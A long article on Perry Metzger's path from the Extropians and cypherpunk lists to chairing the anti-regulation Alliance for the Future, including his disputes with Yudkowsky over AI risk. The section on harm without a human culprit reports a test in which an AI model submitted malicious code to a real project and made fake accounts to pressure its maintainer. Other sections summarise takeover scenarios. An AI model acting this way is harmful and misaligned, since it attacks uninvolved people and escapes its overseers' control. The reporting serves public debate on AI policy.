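# Perry Metzger, from the Extropians List to the Alliance for the Future

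## Who is Perry Metzger, and what circles did he come from?

Perry Metzger is a computer scientist who has argued about technology and state power on the internet since the early 1990s. In 1991 he started the Extropians list, an email discussion group for a mostly libertarian movement that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. He later became a persistent online opponent of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He now chairs the Alliance for the Future (AFTF), a Washington nonprofit formed in 2024 to oppose AI regulation.

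According to Alliance for the Future's *About Us* page, Metzger is also an entrepreneur and consultant, and the founder and chief executive of a "stealth" AI startup, one that has not yet made its product public. He therefore runs a company in the industry whose regulation he opposes.

His longest-running public work is the Cryptography mailing list, a moderated forum on encryption and the laws that govern it, which opened in late 1996. The list's *April 2025 Archives by date* (2025) shows subscribers still posting almost three decades later. The pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto announced Bitcoin there in October 2008, as CryptoCoinsNews recounted in an article on the currency's Extropian roots. The same article quotes Metzger's description of himself as a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist, Systems and Security Geek, Molecular Manufacturing Semi-Pro." A market anarchist wants private contracts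 to replace the state, and molecular manufacturing is the proposed building of objects atom by atom.

In July 2004, Metzger had just started a blog. In *Perry Metzger's Undiminished Capacity* (2004), another blogger expected it to match Metzger's output "in legendary times" on mailing lists and Usenet, an early internet discussion network.

### The Extropians

The philosopher Max More gave the movement its principles. "Extropy" was coined to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The magazine *Extropy* first appeared in 1988, and More and Tom Bell later founded the Extropy Institute to promote the ideas. Extropians expected science to let people live indefinitely. Until then, many put their hopes in cryonics, freezing the dead in case later medicine can revive them. They also discussed nanotechnology, space colonies, artificial intelligence and "uploading", transferring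 a human mind to a computer.

Their politics drew as much notice as their technology. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) introduced them as people who wanted to be immortal and to privatise the oceans and the air. In his essay *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel judged that the vast majority were radical libertarians who would abolish all or nearly all government. He thought the movement was unusual because it combined technological optimism with libertarian politics.

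The two halves are logically connected. In the principles that CryptoCoinsNews quoted, More held that better ideas emerge through "an evolutionary process of creation, mutation, and critical selection". People must be free to experiment and criticise for this process to work, and a central authority that can forbid experiments will stop it. Anyone who believes this and hopes that experiments will one day defeat death has a strong personal reason to distrust regulators.

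Metzger was one of the political radicals on the Extropians list. In *Re: disappointing responses* (April 1997), he wrote that he had been a socialist for many years and had changed sides as an adult. He now called himself an anarcho-capitalist, meaning he believed that markets should supply even law and defence. He offered his conversion as an example of good thinking, writing that wisdom begins with the ability to admit an error and revise a closely held view. In *Extropian views* (September 1997), he denied having any obligations to other people beyond those he had freely accepted, though he said he did help others because he felt like it.

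### Starting the list, and leaving it

Metzger described the list's founding in a July 1997 message, *AMG, statism, fuzzy thinking, etc* (1997). He had asked More for permission to open an electronic discussion ground for readers of *Extropy*, which he meant as a "clubhouse" and not a place to recruit people. He wrote that the world was full of "statists, deathists, Rifkinites" (Rifkinites were followers of Jeremy Rifkin, a prominent critic of biotechnology), and that one sometimes wanted to talk with people who already agreed on the basics. His examples of good topics were how a society without a state could defend itself, how to build the first "assemblers" (the machines of molecular manufacturing), and whether any drug really improves thinking. A subscriber who favoured regulation had prompted the message, and Metzger wished that person would go elsewhere.

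Fehlinger (2001), a subscriber to the Extropians list, wrote in *Diminishing degrees of separation* that he was astonished to learn that Metzger, whom he knew only from one abrasive message from 1997, had started the list. More (2001) confirmed this in May 2001, in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*. He wrote that Metzger had been "an incredibly prolific poster" before going "cold turkey", and had since made plenty of money, as far as More could tell. He added that it had been "a while" since anyone on the list had heard from Metzger.

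Metzger's departure is harder to date because he left at least twice, the first time in a period with almost no public record. The early list was private. A notice in a surviving digest of the Extropians mailing list forbade subscribers to forward messages without the author's permission, and the public archive seems to begin only in 1996. However, More kept a private copy. In 1999, he wrote in *Re: Nextropians* that he had practically everything since the list began "in 1991 or 1992".

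Metzger's own recollection is therefore the best evidence for his first exit. In *Is "Extropian Greed" an oxymoron?* (1997), posted on 31 March, he wrote that he had left the list "many years ago" and had recently rejoined. He had noticed that he spent much more time praising wealth than acquiring it. Two days later, in *disappointing responses* (1997), he credited Tim May, a cryptography activist, with asking him bluntly why he wasn't rich if he was so smart. Metzger stopped posting all day and worked on his finances.

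The list opened in 1991, so "many years" before 1997 suggests a date between about 1992 and 1994. The list's activity figures for 23 May to 3 June 1994, which Wilson (1994) forwarded in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, offer slight support, since Metzger is in neither of the two top-ten rankings. But the figures cover only 24 messages from 21 people, and the rankings name just 14 of those people. Metzger could have posted once without being listed, or not posted at all during that period.

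Metzger's second stay was short. He was back by the end of March 1997, and his last known message is the one on obligations from 13 September 1997. When More wrote in 2001, Metzger had probably not posted for more than three years. Yudkowsky had subscribed by November 1996, announced in February 1997 that he was leaving, and was posting again by that October, so it is uncertain whether the two men ever met on the list in those years.

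### The cypherpunks and the fight over cryptography

Metzger spent much of the 1990s in a second circle, the cypherpunks, a group of activists and programmers who promoted strong cryptography as a protection against state power. They were organised around a mailing list started in 1992, and shared members with the Extropians from the start. May (1992) advertised the new list to the Extropians that November in *Cypherpunks List (fwd)*. He wrote that it had about a hundred subscribers, including several active Extropians, and that they discussed digital cash and "remailers", which strip the sender's name from an email. Hal Finney, later the first person to receive a Bitcoin transaction, had already helped to write a remailer. May did note a political difference, which was that the cypherpunks included socialists and Marxists as well as libertarians and almost never argued about politics.

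A dispute with the US government held the cypherpunks together. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and strong encryption is the kind that even an intelligence agency cannot break. By the early 1990s an ordinary computer could run it. Officials feared losing the ability to intercept the messages of criminals and foreign powers, so they classed cryptographic software as a munition, which meant that exporting it required a licence. They also promoted the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that came with "key escrow", meaning that a spare key would be available to the authorities. In *The Cyphernomicon*, a long guide to the movement's ideas, May (1994) placed the cypherpunks "at the center of the storm" over these plans.

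The export rules led to the argument that code is speech, which people continued to make long afterwards. In 1994 Phil Karn, a cypherpunk and engineer, sued the State Department because it had ruled that a printed book, *Applied Cryptography*, could be exported freely, but that a floppy disk with the same source code was a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician supported by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that requiring an export licence for source code violated the First Amendment. He said that source code is a text in which one programmer explains a method to others, and that the amendment protects the publication of texts, especially against rules that make an author get official permission first. The government answered that code differs from an essay because a computer can run it, and that the licence was aimed at what the program did, not at what its author thought.

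That reply has some merit, since a disk of encryption code is a tool as well as an explanation. Bernstein still won, as did the law professor Peter Junger in a similar suit, and in 2000 the government lifted its limits on the key length of exported encryption. The cypherpunks saw this as programmers defeating a security argument that most of Washington had taken for granted.

Metzger was an organiser and a polemicist in these circles. By September 1994 he was proposing a specialised mailing list for cryptography. *Re: Mailing list for cryptography* (1994) contains his proposal and the cool response to it. One subscriber pointed out that the cypherpunks list existed to keep the technical and social sides together, and another thought there were already too many forums. Two years later he went ahead. In *Swan song* (1996), his farewell to the cypherpunks, he complained that after his "four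 or five years" there, noise had overwhelmed the list. He promised a successor that he would run "very tightly", even if some people called him a fascist for it.

The farewell is also his clearest statement of how to fight a government over technology. He wrote that cypherpunks file lawsuits, develop protocols, start companies and above all write code. They do not wait for the administration to move or sit about "discussing warmed over theories about personal freedom". He recalled with pleasure that, in the early days, a lawyer for the National Security Agency had described a nightmare in which every cheap telephone contained strong encryption, and Karn had remarked that the group now had its design specification.

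The new list still covered politics. Its launch notice, *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1996), included export controls and laws restricting cryptography among the proper topics. Metzger did not always keep to the dry tone he asked of others. In September 1997 he sent subscribers a two-paragraph outburst, *Privacy Extremists* (1997), which he labelled a flame. He wrote that opponents called people like him extremists for refusing to fall for the "tired" argument about child molesters, terrorists and drug dealers. He thought officials invoked frightening cases to win powers that the public did not want them to have.

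These messages contain no mention of a lawsuit Metzger brought or software he wrote for the cause, so they don't justify crediting him with the legal victory. They do show that he left both the Extropians and the cypherpunks with the same complaint, that clever people were talking when they should have been acting. At this stage, acting did not include lobbying. In *Practical Extropianism* (May 1997), he told a newcomer that he gave heavily to libertarian causes but had become much less active himself. He thought it better to stick to his own field and give a couple of hours' earnings to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, than to spend tens of hours on "amateur politics".

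### The Singularity, in Metzger's words

Both circles used the term "Singularity", which recurs in the later quarrels over AI. It means a predicted point after which technological change is too fast or too strange for present-day humans to understand. The best-known statement of the idea is *Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993). Vinge predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that this would cause the Singularity.

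In 1994 Jeff Gostin, a subscriber to the cypherpunks list, asked what the word meant. Metzger's answer survives as a quotation in Gostin's next message. Metzger wrote that the rate of progress was increasing, and that the increase was itself increasing, so at some point in the next century more change would happen in an hour than in all of human history to date. The world would then be "not merely odd" but incomprehensible "TO US", though the people alive at the time would presumably not notice.

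Five thousand years of recorded history come to about 44 million hours. For one hour to hold as much change as all of them, progress must run about 44 million times faster than its historical average, which takes a little over 25 doublings. Metzger's Singularity is the point at which progress becomes too fast for humans to understand, and it depends as much on the observer's limits as on the shape of the curve. Gostin wondered whether this meant a point where the curve goes vertical and its slope is undefined. Metzger's definition doesn't require that, because a rate can keep doubling forever and remain finite at every moment.

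Unlike Vinge's version, Metzger's does not name a cause. He spoke of progress in general and mentioned neither AI nor any danger from it. Still, he expected change on this scale within a century, so it is reasonable to infer that his later dissent from Yudkowsky did not begin from doubt that machines could become powerful. The 1994 message alone is weak evidence for this, but his later writing strengthens it. In *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence* (January 2004), a direct reply to Yudkowsky, he took it for granted that future entities would design their own descendants and that intelligence would guide much of the change to come, but he did not accept that competition among such entities would stop.

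## What do Metzger and Yudkowsky disagree about, and since when?

The earliest known exchange between Metzger and Yudkowsky about AI is Metzger's reply to him in January 2004. The usual account is that Metzger has disputed Yudkowsky's arguments about AI risk since the 1990s, but Yudkowsky did not believe those arguments then. He wanted superintelligent machines to arrive as soon as possible and was sure they would be good.

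### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In *Interim purpose*, Yudkowsky (1996) shared with the Extropians list a conversation he had had with Tim Freeman, a reader of his website. Freeman thought people should try to make the Singularity as likely as possible, even if it came later. Yudkowsky answered that the quickest path was also the most likely to succeed, because he doubted that the world had much time left. He thought that if the Singularity had not come by 2035, it never would. Freeman also worried that people revived from cryonic storage might be little more than pets. Yudkowsky replied that "the Powers", the superintelligent beings of the future, "will be ethical", and that he was "more certain of that than I am of the sun rising tomorrow." He thought such beings would destroy people for their spare atoms only if human survival threatened them and human life had no meaning.

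Yudkowsky saw AI as the remedy for threats to human survival. In late 1998 another subscriber, Billy Brown, quoted him as wanting to beat the nanotechnologists, whose "grey goo" (runaway machines that copy themselves) would otherwise "get us" within a few years. Yudkowsky added that he would trust an AI over any human. Two critics on the list told him to worry more about AI. Brown replied that he did not trust any single being with unlimited power, and that December the philosopher Nick Bostrom told Yudkowsky that a machine could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally.

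Metzger was on the list for part of 1997, but his known complaints from that year are about other things. In *eyelash gnats* (May 1997), he was "really disappointed" at the number of fools on the list. His examples were a claim that tiny insects hold eyelashes in place, perpetual motion machines, and praise of Cuba as a socialist paradise. In 2001 More remarked on Metzger's silence, but by February 2002 Metzger was posting again, objecting to HTML email in *Re: EXTROPY*. He and Yudkowsky may have argued in 1997 or 2002, but in 1997 Yudkowsky was an enthusiast for superintelligence.

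By December 2004 Yudkowsky had reversed himself. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a message that month to SL4, another futurist mailing list, he called his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligence a mistake. He explained that his parents and others had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and in arguing against it he had talked himself into believing that intelligence and morality were also linked in machines, where the link did not hold.

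In 2004, Yudkowsky still wanted to build superintelligence. He wanted someone to create a "Friendly AI", designed from the start to be safe, before someone else "hacks together" a dangerous one, and he wrote as someone who meant to build it himself. He now considers Friendly AI a failed project, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). Metzger has therefore argued against at least two of Yudkowsky's positions, in 2004 his hope of building a safe superintelligence first, and today his view that nobody should build one.

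### The argument Yudkowsky makes now

Yudkowsky made his case most recently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares. His core argument has four steps.

1. AI can far exceed human ability, perhaps suddenly. In the 2004 message, Yudkowsky criticised a forecast in which AI improved only as fast as people built better computers. He thought an AI might reach a threshold, possibly still below human level, at which it could improve its own design. Each improvement would then make it better at finding the next. He called this going "FOOM". *Foom & Doom 1* describes the classic scenario, in which a small team's unimpressive program becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

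2. Its goals need not be human goals. People often take this to mean that a machine would misunderstand its instructions. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in a note he later added to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that he had never claimed a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand. The difficulty is to make it want what humans want, and human values are too complex to specify in a few lines. His standard illustration is a machine that wants only to make paperclips. It doesn't hate anyone, but people are made of atoms that it could use, which is the possibility he had waved away in 1996.

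3. A first failure may be irreversible. If a system is more capable than all of humanity and has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to switch it off and try again. A careful developer can't simply wait until the method is perfect, either. In *On AGI Ruin*, a commentary on one of Yudkowsky's essays, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it central to the case that other groups will soon be able to build whatever the first group can.

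4. So development should stop until someone knows how to do it safely. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to enforce this.

Each step relies on the ones before it, so a critic needs to break only one.

### Metzger's side

Metzger's objections are much harder to document than Yudkowsky's argument. In August 2023 he discussed AI and extinction on *AI-pocalypse Now?*, an episode of the podcast The Dynamist that also featured the political scientist Jon Askonas. The episode's description includes the question of whether "doomerism" comes from science fiction or from a public relations effort, but not Metzger's answer. It calls him the founder of Alliance for the Future, although the nonprofit was not formed until the following year, and directs listeners to his Substack newsletter, *Diminished Capacity*.

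By December 2024 the quarrel had turned to whether Metzger described his opponents fairly. On X, users can propose notes that correct other people's posts. Birdwatch Archive (2024) preserves one in which an anonymous user wrote that there was no evidence that Yudkowsky or other "Doomers" had made the claims Metzger attributed to them, and that Metzger had a history of such errors. The note does not repeat the disputed claims, and the user chose its label, "misinformed or potentially misleading," from a menu. It is one hostile reader's opinion and not enough to establish that Metzger misrepresented anyone, but it does show that some of the argument was about what Yudkowsky had said.

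Metzger's messages of 1994 and 2004 suggest that he accepts the first step. In 2004 he disputed that competition would end. According to the thread's title, Darwinian dynamics were "unlikely to apply to superintelligence". Natural selection works on differences that offspring inherit, over many generations. A superintelligence that copied its goals into every successor without error would leave selection no differences to act on, and one that had already seized all the available resources would have no rivals. But if several entities want the same matter and energy, the better designs will spread at the expense of the worse ones, even if every design is deliberate rather than the result of random mutation.

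Competition matters to Yudkowsky's case because a failure is easier to survive if no single AI is in charge. Brown had made this point to him in 1998. Brown thought humanity was more likely to come through the Singularity "in decent shape" if a large community of near-equals brought it about, since they would limit one another and could stop any member that turned dangerous.

Yudkowsky has a strong reply. If self-improvement is fast enough, the first AI to pass the threshold will get too far ahead for the others to restrain it. Even a lasting balance of power among AIs would protect humans only if some of the powerful AIs cared about them. Competition could make things worse, because an AI that uses resources to keep people alive has fewer left for beating its rivals. Metzger's objection therefore weakens the prediction that one machine will take over the world, but it does not show that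 people would be safe among many AIs. To show that, he would need a reason to expect some of the competing AIs to stay on humanity's side, and he is not known to have given one.

### Speed, nanotechnology and working things out in advance

Metzger's 1994 description of the Singularity concerned progress in general, not a single machine, so it offers only a hint of how fast he thought one system could pull ahead of the rest. Someone who expects smooth progress across the world has less reason to fear a sudden takeover, because the defenders' technology improves along with the attacker's. But smooth progress across the world is compatible with a very sharp jump in one laboratory, so the 1994 message does not settle what Metzger thought, let alone who is right.

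Brown made the engineering case for gradual change. Yudkowsky had written in 1996 that the Singularity might come precisely 14 hours after he, or the right sort of enhanced human, walked into a nanotechnology laboratory. Brown thought that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, and that designing anything more ambitious would take more effort than designing everything in present-day civilisation. Until someone removed this bottleneck, progress would come in "baby steps", and no group would be far ahead. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes human designers, while Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would remove the bottleneck. Still, a machine must also be built and tested, and thinking faster does not speed up every experiment. That is a good reason to doubt the 14 hours, but a weaker reason to doubt the danger, since an AI could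 do great harm without nanotechnology.

The two men also differ in temperament over how much anyone can work out before a system exists. By 2004 Yudkowsky had decided that a safe AI had to rest on a complete theory and use only algorithms whose workings he understood. He "yearned" for the days when he thought he could throw clever-looking algorithms at the problem. Metzger leaned the other way. In a 2007 reader's comment on Econlib, he dismissed *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson's blog about correcting errors in human reasoning, to which Yudkowsky also contributed. Metzger complained that the blog's ideas mostly failed when he examined them closely, though he mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor AI.

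His example came from physics, where new measurements of fundamental constants often fall outside the previous best measurement's margin of error, so physicists keep underestimating their mistakes. Metzger thought such systematic errors were difficult or impossible to find in advance. He said Hanson insisted that the physicists were being dishonest with themselves but could not tell them what to do differently. Hanson replied in the same comment thread that anyone whose error bars are consistently too narrow should widen them.

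Hanson's advice is sound and tells the physicists what to do, though it won't help them find the errors. It also applies to AI. If experts can't foresee their own mistakes even about the constants of nature, nobody should have much confidence in a detailed theory of how an unbuilt superintelligence will behave. That counts equally against Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster and any developer's confidence that the first superintelligence will be safe.

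Other critics have demanded evidence directly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks support from real AI systems. A commenter, S.K., whose notes accompany the essay in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answered with examples of real systems behaving in ways that almost no ordinary human would. In one, the chatbot GPT-4o took on a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post its messages on Reddit. Such cases support the claim that AI minds can be strange, but they are much weaker evidence that a system will pursue a fixed goal against all resistance.

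### How other Extropians answer him

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky held an online debate with three veterans of the Extropians list: Max More, the researcher Anders Sandberg, and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More. Metzger did not take part, and the views that follow are the debaters', not his. The main account, in Mindplex, is by a writer who places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp".

More argued that caution also kills, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and advanced AI might help to prevent it. This argument may be personal for Metzger. In 2001 Fehlinger reported that a friend described him as a man who intended to live forever and said so as matter-of-factly as if he were talking about buying a car.

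About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI could save all of them, a year's delay would mean the deaths of less than 1% of the people now alive. If we count only those now alive, the delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point. More's argument is therefore strong against a pause that lasts for decades or doesn't improve safety, but weak against a short pause that does.

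Sandberg took a middle position, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the debate. He considered the risks real but thought that several layers of imperfect safeguards might be enough. This is the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each slice has holes but the holes rarely line up. If five independent safeguards each stop nine failures out of ten, only one failure in 100,000 gets through all five. But a superintelligence trying to escape could search for a way past all five, so their failures would no longer be independent and that figure would not hold. The model suits accidents and limited systems much better than it suits the adversary Yudkowsky has in mind.

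The debaters also disagreed about "black boxes". Yudkowsky argued that nobody can inspect today's language models well enough to know why they do what they do, and that a superintelligence built by the same methods would lead to extinction. Others answered that these models may only be tools for building the next kind of AI, which could be transparent. Nobody has described such a system in detail. Vita-More told the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, and yet "We're not aligned." People live with such differences largely because no one person is strong enough to impose their aims on everybody else, but Yudkowsky's argument is about a superintelligence that would be.

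In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, John Clark (2025) backed a related objection from Ben Goertzel. Clark had been on a mailing list with both men in the late 1990s. Goertzel conceded that nobody can be certain AI won't cause human extinction, but called the leap from there to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". This is a fair criticism of the book's title, but the case for caution mostly stands, since a substantial chance of extinction would be reason enough to slow down.

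The sharpest division was over what to do. Yudkowsky proposed a global treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would consider the outcome a success if humanity survived, even if that took a conventional war. His opponents preferred a "technological immune system" to total control, with defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases.

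The computer scientist Mark Miller raised a more specific objection to a ban in a separate four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which the Lifeboat Foundation publicised. Miller argued that a pause would make it more likely that a single AI ends up dominating the world, which he sees as the greatest danger. For example, law-abiding developers might stop while a secret project carries on without rivals. Yudkowsky is willing to bomb data centres to stop such projects, so the remaining dispute is over whether governments could find every one in time.

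## How did the Alliance for the Future come about, and what did it argue?

By 2023 Metzger had dropped his 1997 advice to leave politics to a think tank. That year a commenter on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, described Metzger's tweets about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and whose donors fund much work on AI risk. According to the commenter, Metzger said that EA billionaires had installed anti-AI policy in the European Union and might do the same in the United States, and that pro-AI groups should fight back. This second-hand account is the earliest known report of him calling for an organised opposition.

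### The funding he was reacting to

In October 2023 Politico examined the American side of this funding in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Horizon fellows later worked for all three senators the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on for AI legislation. Open Philanthropy also gave $97 million in two grants to CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, and more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 to the RAND Corporation for research on AI and biosecurity.

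Meanwhile a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, was proposing that the government license advanced AI. He told contacts that he had shared his plan with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the draft was not yet final.

Critics suspected that the network served the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that many grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that his institute did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or steer them to particular offices. In a second Politico article, *DC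 vs. Silicon Valley*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, argued that data on catastrophes are scarce because they have not happened yet, and that this does not make the concern unfounded.

The grants show that people worried about AI risk had unusual access to American lawmakers, but not that donors dictated any law, and they aren't evidence about the European Union. Many of Politico's critics also had very different aims from Metzger's. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from regulating bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She wanted rules for the AI systems already in use, while Metzger wanted pro-AI groups to resist regulation.

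The economist Robin Hanson told Politico that plenty of people in technology disagreed with the effective altruists, as Metzger did, but that they "don't have funding or organizations to make a counter-position".

### Founding, people and money

The Alliance for the Future (AFTF) launched with an article on X in early 2024, probably in late February or March. Its manifesto is undated, but it treats the February 2024 scandal over political bias in Google's Gemini model as recent, and a reader commenting beneath it looks forward to a visit to Washington in April.

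AFTF is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Under US tax law, such groups may lobby without the limits placed on charities and do not have to name their donors publicly.

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) lists Metzger as chairman of the board on its staff page. The other two members are Guillaume Verdon, who runs the AI hardware startup Extropic, and Jon Askonas, Metzger's fellow guest on The Dynamist in 2023. Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer who wrote a newsletter on AI, was the first executive director and now appears under "Alumni". The page lists no founder. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* calls Chau "founder and director", whereas The Dynamist gave the title of founder to Metzger. Metzger may well have helped to start AFTF, but chairman is the only title AFTF gives him.

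AFTF's finances are almost entirely unknown. Federal lobbying records list it as a client of Hilltop Advocacy, a consulting firm, from 17 February 2025, about a year after the launch. The registration gives no amount, and no tax return showing AFTF's income or spending has come to light. Other opponents of AI regulation had far more to spend by then, so Hanson's remark about missing money no longer held. Fortune (2025) reported in August on Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC, a type of political fund that can spend without limit on elections. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

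### Verdon and effective accelerationism

Verdon's seat on the board connects AFTF to effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants people to develop AI faster and opposes most regulation of it. "Beff Jezos", whom *Forbes* later identified as Verdon, introduced the movement in a May 2022 tweet, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. As Dodds explained in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, the name is a pun on effective altruism, which Verdon has called a "death cult".

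Verdon's case for speed starts from physics. The second law of thermodynamics implies that energy in a closed system spreads out until nobody can use it. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter tends to arrange itself in forms that hasten this process, including living things. Verdon's followers conclude that the purpose of life is to use as much energy as possible. They argue that humanity must therefore spread to the stars, which requires ever more powerful intelligence, first markets and then machines. In their view, anyone who slows AI down is condemning humanity to one fragile planet.

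England's theory is contested, but the argument would fail even if he were right, because nature's tendency towards something is no reason to help it along. Gravity, for example, gives nobody a duty to drop things. The Extropians took their name from the opposite of entropy, which is compatible with celebrating entropy's increase because living things keep themselves in order by spreading disorder around them. It is still odd to find an Extropian on a board with a man who celebrates that increase.

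Many people who use the label ignore the cosmology. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Dodds that for him e/acc was about solving present problems. In an interview shortly after the launch, Chau described e/acc as a movement with positions on the meaning of life and AFTF as a much more practical organisation.

He had a political reason to do so. According to Transformer, Verdon has said that he is indifferent to the idea of human extinction, a position unlikely to win over many members of Congress. Metzger shared a board with Verdon, but that is no evidence that he agrees. The LessWrong commenter had predicted in 2023 that accelerationist lobbies would talk in public only about cures and living standards. AFTF's later essays fit that prediction, but writers who simply cared about those subjects would have produced similar essays.

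### The manifesto

AFTF published the manifesto unsigned in Chau's newsletter. It uses "I" once, in a passage addressed to conservatives, which suggests that one person wrote at least part of it. Its sentences therefore can't safely be credited to Metzger.

Its main rule is to punish harmful acts and leave the technology alone. If someone writes a C++ program to defraud people, the law punishes the fraudster, not every C++ programmer or the inventors of the language. Alliance for the Future claimed that societies have "always" handled new technology this way, and included cars and electricity among its examples. This is wrong, because governments license drivers, set crash standards for cars and enforce wiring codes, all before anyone gets hurt. A more defensible version is that such rules need a special justification. Chau came close to this in his interview when he said he would support,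 or at least not oppose, a new law that went after bad actors and did negligible harm to ordinary users.

Metzger endorsed a similar principle in a letter to Senate leaders on 28 May 2025, which he signed as chairman (Alliance for the Future, 2025). He asked them to keep a House provision that would temporarily stop new state laws aimed specifically at AI. He wrote that more than a thousand AI bills were pending in the states, and stressed that states could still enforce "technology-neutral" laws on consumer protection, civil rights and public safety. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1.

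AFTF also argued that licensing AI is unworkable because AI is "a process, not an object". In its view, AI is a set of statistical methods, some of which a programmer could write in one night. AFTF expected companies to use these methods everywhere soon, so a licensing agency would have to supervise the formulas and software of nearly every business in the country. That is a good objection to a law that covers all machine learning, but it has little force against one that covers only the most expensive models. AFTF itself drew this distinction when it contrasted programs written in one night with "billion-dollar models".

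In its argument about free speech, AFTF put more weight on political bias than on the obvious precedent, the cypherpunks' court victory over the export of source code. It quoted a paper on Gemini in which Google described choosing outside experts partly by the topics in President Biden's executive order on AI, and inferred that government policy was shaping Gemini's answers. The quotation supports only the narrower point that officials influenced which risks Google tested for.

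Chau said in his interview that experts had told him the First Amendment would protect the code and data of open models, and probably their weights, though he admitted that the weights were more disputed. Weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Nobody can read a method from a list of weights the way a programmer can from source code, so Bernstein's argument from the 1990s applies less well to them.

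AFTF wanted developers to publish their models for economic and political reasons. Training a large model costs tens of millions of dollars, but others can adapt a published one cheaply. Outsiders can look for security flaws, and engineers without rich employers can take part. Above all, many competing models would keep a few West Coast companies from deciding what everybody reads. This resembles the Extropian case for dispersed power. However, a developer who finds a dangerous flaw after publishing a model cannot recall the copies.

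### Harm without a human culprit

The rule about punishing misuse assumes that a person is misusing something. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

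A human who did this would be an obvious candidate for a hacking charge. But the institute attributed the conduct to a failure of alignment, meaning that the AI system did not pursue the goals its makers intended. There may therefore be no person with the guilty intent that such charges usually require.

AFTF could answer that the law also covers carelessness. The testers had left the model's internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, and a court could make whoever runs a system that way pay for the damage. This would still regulate consequences, and it would probably work well for ordinary accidents.

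The threat of a lawsuit works badly when the possible damage is more than the company is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $10 million. That gives it a thousandth of the incentive it should have. For risks of that size, somebody has to check the system beforehand or require the firm to carry enough insurance, and both are rules about the technology.

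### Who gains from regulation?

Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve established firms, for example by shutting out new competitors. Alliance for the Future opposed all new agencies and licensing schemes that would have this effect. It wrote that "legacy players" throughout history had tried to regulate newer rivals out of existence.

Regulation can favour large companies because compliance often costs about the same whatever a company's size. A $10 million bill is 0.1% of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 billion, but 50% for one that takes in $20 million. Raji made this point in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asking Congress to require licences. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden only companies that were already rich, leaving startups with an advantage.

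After Metzger's 2025 letter, AFTF used the capture argument against state laws. In January 2026 it signed a coalition letter, organised by Americans for Prosperity (2026), asking Congress to override those laws temporarily. The group argued in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* that complex and inconsistent rules favour large firms, which can afford the lawyers.

By late 2026 several of those large firms were asking for regulation. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the positions of five of them:

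| Company | What it proposed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that could test the most advanced models and block dangerous releases |
| Google | An industry-funded body, supervised by government, to which developers would certify their own models |
| Microsoft (in 2023) | Licences for deploying powerful models and for the data centres that train them |
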